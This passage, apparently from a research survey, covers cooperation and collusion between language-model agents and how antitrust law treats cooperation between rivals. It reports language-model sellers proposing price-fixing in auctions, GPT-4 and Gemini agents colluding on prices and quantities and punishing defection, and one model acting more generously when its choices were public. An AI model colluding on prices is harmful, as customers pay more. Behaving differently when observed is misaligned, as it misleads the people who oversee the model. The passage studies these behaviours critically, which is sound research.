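GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as much as its own if the prompt called that model its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It was often willing to shut down so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never to do so for its "fork", although the two descriptions differed only in that word. It gave other models more credits when its choices were public, which suggests reputation also influenced its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

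Claude Fable 5.1 valued the credits of nearly every other model as much as its own and would shut down to keep the other model running. It behaved much the same when its choices were public, so its help probably wasn't an attempt to earn favours. It was more willing to let the other model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games.

These exchange rates play the same role as the dependence weights in Pant and Yu's games. But the models here gave full weight to agents they didn't depend on, and a single word could change what they would sacrifice.

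The choices had no real consequences, and Perrault and Wilder warn that the results may not predict behaviour in other settings. Of the ordinary GLM 5.3 responses sampled, 19 percent mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation.

### Incentives, wording, training or skill?

CoopEval gives the clearest evidence that incentives matter, because the rules changed while the models and their goal stayed the same. The bonus for o3 also suggests that incentives matter. But nobody pays a language model, so its incentives exist only as words in a prompt. Tewolde and colleagues told the CoopEval models to maximise their own points, and the models defected in one-off games. Their defection partly shows that they follow instructions, and it doesn't show what they would do with a vaguer goal.

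In the Energy Society, agents donated frequently or not at all depending only on how their goal was worded. Wording mattered less in the study of free information, where asking o3 to cooperate was not enough. The tournament between teams is harder to interpret because Tonini and Galke changed the stated goal along with the list of opponents.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably behaved so differently with the same prompts because they were trained differently. None of the seven studies trained a model in different ways and compared the results, so they can't identify which part of training is responsible. Perrault and Wilder expect future models to have more stable dispositions, since developers have reasons to train agents that behave consistently toward others.

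An agent's lack of skill can look like selfishness or generosity. In CoopEval, GPT-4o often failed to use a mediator even when doing so was in its own interest. Donors in the Energy Society gave energy to agents that wasted most of it. But more capable models don't always cooperate more. Yadav and colleagues' study of free information found almost no correlation between general ability and tasks completed across eight models, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

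### Do the agents choose how much to appropriate?

None of the seven studies lets an agent choose how much effort to put into appropriation separately from how much it contributes to a joint total. Cooperate to Compete comes closest. A player can help one rival and attack another in the same turn, and the troops it sends as help come from a separate allowance that it can't use for itself. But the players fight over a fixed set of territories, so they have no joint product to appropriate.

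In CoopEval and Shapley-Coop, agents can bargain for a larger share of a joint gain, but bargaining doesn't use up resources they could have used to produce more. Perrault and Wilder's models only choose a division from a menu.

In the Energy Society, an agent can appropriate part of another's reward at a net loss to the group, though Hansen and colleagues didn't design it for this purpose. Suppose one agent will correctly answer a question worth 500 units. A second agent that also answers it correctly takes 250 of those units and adds nothing to the total, while spending energy of its own. Agents made more overlapping choices when they were maximising their own energy (12.8 per run) than when they had the group goal (8.6). But they chose at the same time, so some overlaps were probably accidental. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion before each choice, overlaps rose to about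 21 per run under both goals.

Researchers could test appropriation directly by giving two language-model agents the budgets from Chiambaretto and colleagues' contest model. With budgets of 70 and 30, each agent should spend 25 on appropriation if it cares only about its own payoff. An agent that spent less might be generous, or it might have failed to work out its best reply. Explaining the calculation to some agents would help distinguish these two explanations.

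## When does cooperation between rivals harm everyone else?

Cooperation between rivals harms outsiders when the partners gain by restricting competition instead of by making something better or cheaper. In a game that counts only the partners' payoffs, both kinds of gain look the same, so a profitable cartel counts as a success.

Suppose phone makers A and B sell identical chargers. The price in dollars is 18 minus their combined sales in thousands of chargers. Making a charger costs each firm $6 in its own factory, or $3 in a factory they share. The table leaves out the cost of building the shared factory. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid for the chargers minus what they did pay.

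| | Each firm sells | Price | Combined profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factories, competing sales | 4,000 | $10.00 | $32,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 |
| Shared factory, competing sales | 5,000 | $8.00 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Shared factory, agreed limit on sales | 3,750 | $10.50 | $56,250 | $28,125 | $84,375 |

The shared factory benefits everyone. The limit on sales then earns the firms another $6,250 and costs their customers $21,875. Most of that loss is the extra $2.50 that customers pay for each of the 7,500 chargers they still buy. The rest falls on people who would have bought a charger at $8 but won't at $10.50.

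The limit is also a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means selling less. If A keeps to 3,750, B does best by selling 5,625, which would lower the price to about $8.63. Customers therefore benefit when one partner defects. Repeating the game helped language-model agents cooperate in CoopEval, and it can help a cartel in the same way, because each seller can punish the other for cutting prices.

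Pant and Yu's weights would push the two firms toward a cartel as well. If each firm counted 0.75 of the other's profit as its own (the average of the weights for Sony and Samsung), each would sell 4,000 chargers at $10, and customers would get none of the savings from the shared factory. Under the cooperative reward, which averages the two firms' payoffs, the agents would do best to charge the full cartel price of $10.50.

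### Where competition law draws the line

American antitrust law treats the factory and the sales limit differently. Courts generally hold that a naked restraint, an agreement between rivals that only restricts competition, typically by fixing prices or limiting output, is illegal whatever its supposed benefits. They judge most joint research, production and standard-setting by the rule of reason, weighing any harm to competition against benefits such as lower costs. American Action Forum notes that collaboration often lets firms do research that none of them could do alone.

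A shared standard can help customers or harm them. If A and B agree on a common plug, customers can use either firm's charger with either phone. But if they write the standard so that a cheaper rival can't meet it, customers are worse off. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures. Another cites the 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* case. The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

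The United States has no general official guidelines on when cooperation between rivals breaks antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Pillsbury explains that the old guidelines included "safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable. The FTC has asked whether new guidance should cover algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The underlying law hasn't changed, and a firm can still ask either agency for its opinion of a specific plan.

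The law on collusion also requires an agreement. Two sellers may each keep their prices high without agreeing to, because each realises that a price cut would start a price war. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is usually legal, even though customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel.

### Artificial agents as competing sellers

When artificial sellers charge high prices, they may have explicitly agreed to do so, may be avoiding a price war without an agreement, or may have failed to find the equilibrium. Their messages can reveal an agreement. To distinguish between the other two explanations, researchers can force one seller to undercut its rival and see whether the rival punishes it.

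Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over hundreds of rounds. The prompts told each agent to maximise its profit, and avoided both instructions to cooperate and revealing terms such as "price war". The Nash equilibrium price was 6, and a cartel would have charged 8. Wu and colleagues ran each version five times and describe one run of each in detail:

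| Version | Price the agents reached |
|---|---|
| No messages | About 7, by round 400 |
| Messages in every round | Close to 8 |
| Messages for 400 rounds, then none | Between 7 and 8 |

The agents that could send messages began to agree on prices within the first 30 rounds. They discussed price ranges at first and specific prices later. This is good evidence of explicit agreement, especially since the prompts didn't tell them what to discuss.

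The result without messages is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues call it tacit collusion, which they define as prices staying close together and between 6 and 8 for 200 rounds. But two agents that had merely stopped experimenting at 7 would also meet that definition. Wu and colleagues don't report forcing either agent to undercut the other. They used a GPT-4 version from March 2023 and describe the work as a proof of concept that needs testing on other models.

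The same study includes an evacuation in which 100 agents try to leave a room through three exits. When the agents could tell those nearby which exits were less crowded, all 100 escaped within 50 rounds, compared with an average of 99.8 without messages. Wu and colleagues call this "spontaneous cooperation", and they use the same term for the sellers' high prices. The sellers' cooperation would have harmed their customers, but the evacuees' cooperation harmed nobody outside the room.

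### Cutting quantities without messages

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to sell, and the total determines the price. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini Pro agents play a repeated Cournot game without exchanging messages. Its payoffs match those of the two charger firms once they share a factory. Both agents began at the Nash equilibrium quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled at 3.75, the cartel quantity.

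Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but they count only the two agents' payoffs. In their model, the agents are buyers whose purchases raise the price, so the outsiders are suppliers rather than customers. If the price reflects the suppliers' costs, the suppliers lose exactly as much as the charger customers do.

These agents hadn't simply failed to find the equilibrium. When Yao and colleagues made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other raised its own from 3.75 to 5. After they made the first agent cut back to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. The agents also became more selfish near the end, when little time was left for punishment. When the prompt told them to consider only the current round, they moved to the Nash equilibrium.

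The agents may not have discovered this strategy themselves. Yao and colleagues print an example of their cooperative prompt, from a related game in which agents bid for a shared resource. In it, they tell the agent that everyone gains if all bids fall, and advise it to signal willingness to cooperate, match low bids and punish high ones. If the Cournot agents received a similar prompt, they were largely following instructions. Agents told only to seek the highest total payoff over all rounds changed their quantities slowly, and the result depended on their first moves.

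In games with more than two players, agents that could see only the total quantity behaved erratically, although the total is all they need to calculate their best reply. Their behavior looks more like a failure to find the equilibrium than collusion.

Yao and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour with a weight on the other agent's payoff, which plays the same role as Pant and Yu's interdependence coefficient, D. The weight rose from 0 to 1 in five rounds, although the two agents needed only restraint from each other.

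### An auction with optional messages

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices without seeing those of their competitors, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. Agents were instructed to maximise their profit. They could also send messages, but their instructions included no suggested use for messages and explicitly allowed silence.

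Sellers from all 13 models tried to fix prices. Some proposed minimum prices, and others arranged to take turns. For example, a Grok 4 seller proposed asking prices of 67, 68 and 68 for the three sellers. Another model, o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 varied widely:

| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
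| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta, without reasoning | 19% |

The messages are strong evidence that agents will propose price-fixing even when the prompt doesn't hint at it. The percentages are weaker evidence of how much harm the agents would do, because a proposal isn't yet an agreement, and sellers that agree on a price may still undercut each other. The write-up doesn't compare prices with those in auctions without messages, so it doesn't show how much more the buyers paid. One of the models under test also served as the judge.

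Some high scores involve deals that differ from a sellers' cartel. In a version where sellers couldn't message other sellers, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked for 14, so that they would trade at 32. The judge gave that game 10 out of 10. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price are normally just making a sale. Arranging the price in advance might break the auction's rules and shut out other traders, but it doesn't remove competition between sellers the way a shared minimum price does.

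### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 raises the question of when public support for a rival's proposal becomes an agreement. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the AI industry to slow down, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had publicly supported him. Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to a collective decision (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown would give risk prevention time to catch up with what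 AI can do. He had also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that the companies needn't wait for one to begin work on safety. The companies had not commented on the suit when it was reported, but they could argue that publicly supporting the same idea isn't an agreement to act on it.

The proposed waiver has met wide opposition. The chair of the FTC questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,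 the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law lets the companies cooperate more on safety than the debate suggests.

### What a coopetition game would need

Coopetition-Gym's basic game has no prices or customers. A formula converts agents' contributions into value, so the same increase in payoffs could represent a better product or a higher price for the old one.

Researchers could add customers as players, as the value net does. A customer would choose whether to buy and from whom, and its payoff would be the most it would pay minus the price. If the cooperative reward included customers' payoffs as well as firms', the limit on charger sales would lower the total from $100,000 to $84,375, so the agents would have a reason to avoid it. Under the private reward, customers' payoffs would reflect the harm but wouldn't prevent it unless customers could buy from another seller.

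A simpler change would be to leave the agents' rewards alone and report the effect on outsiders separately, because the total for everyone can rise even when outsiders lose. If the charger firms build the shared factory and also limit their sales, the total rises from $64,000 to $84,375, but the customers end up $3,875 worse off than before the factory existed.

A simulation of competing firms needs to account for customers even when it includes a regulator. Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu (2026), in *Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?*, had four language models choose between a "cooperative" option that supports market stability and an "aggressive" one that cuts prices. In the phase with antitrust monitoring, the game deducts five points for every aggressive choice. They conclude that well-calibrated enforcement can disrupt collusion, but this penalty punishes firms for cutting prices,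 so it would help a cartel hold together.

Researchers would also have to decide which outsiders to count. If AI companies agreed to slow down, their subscribers might get weaker products, but everyone exposed to the risks of AI, including those subscribers, might be safer. Researchers who measured only what customers get for their money would count the slowdown as pure harm, while those who measured only safety would miss what the subscribers lost.
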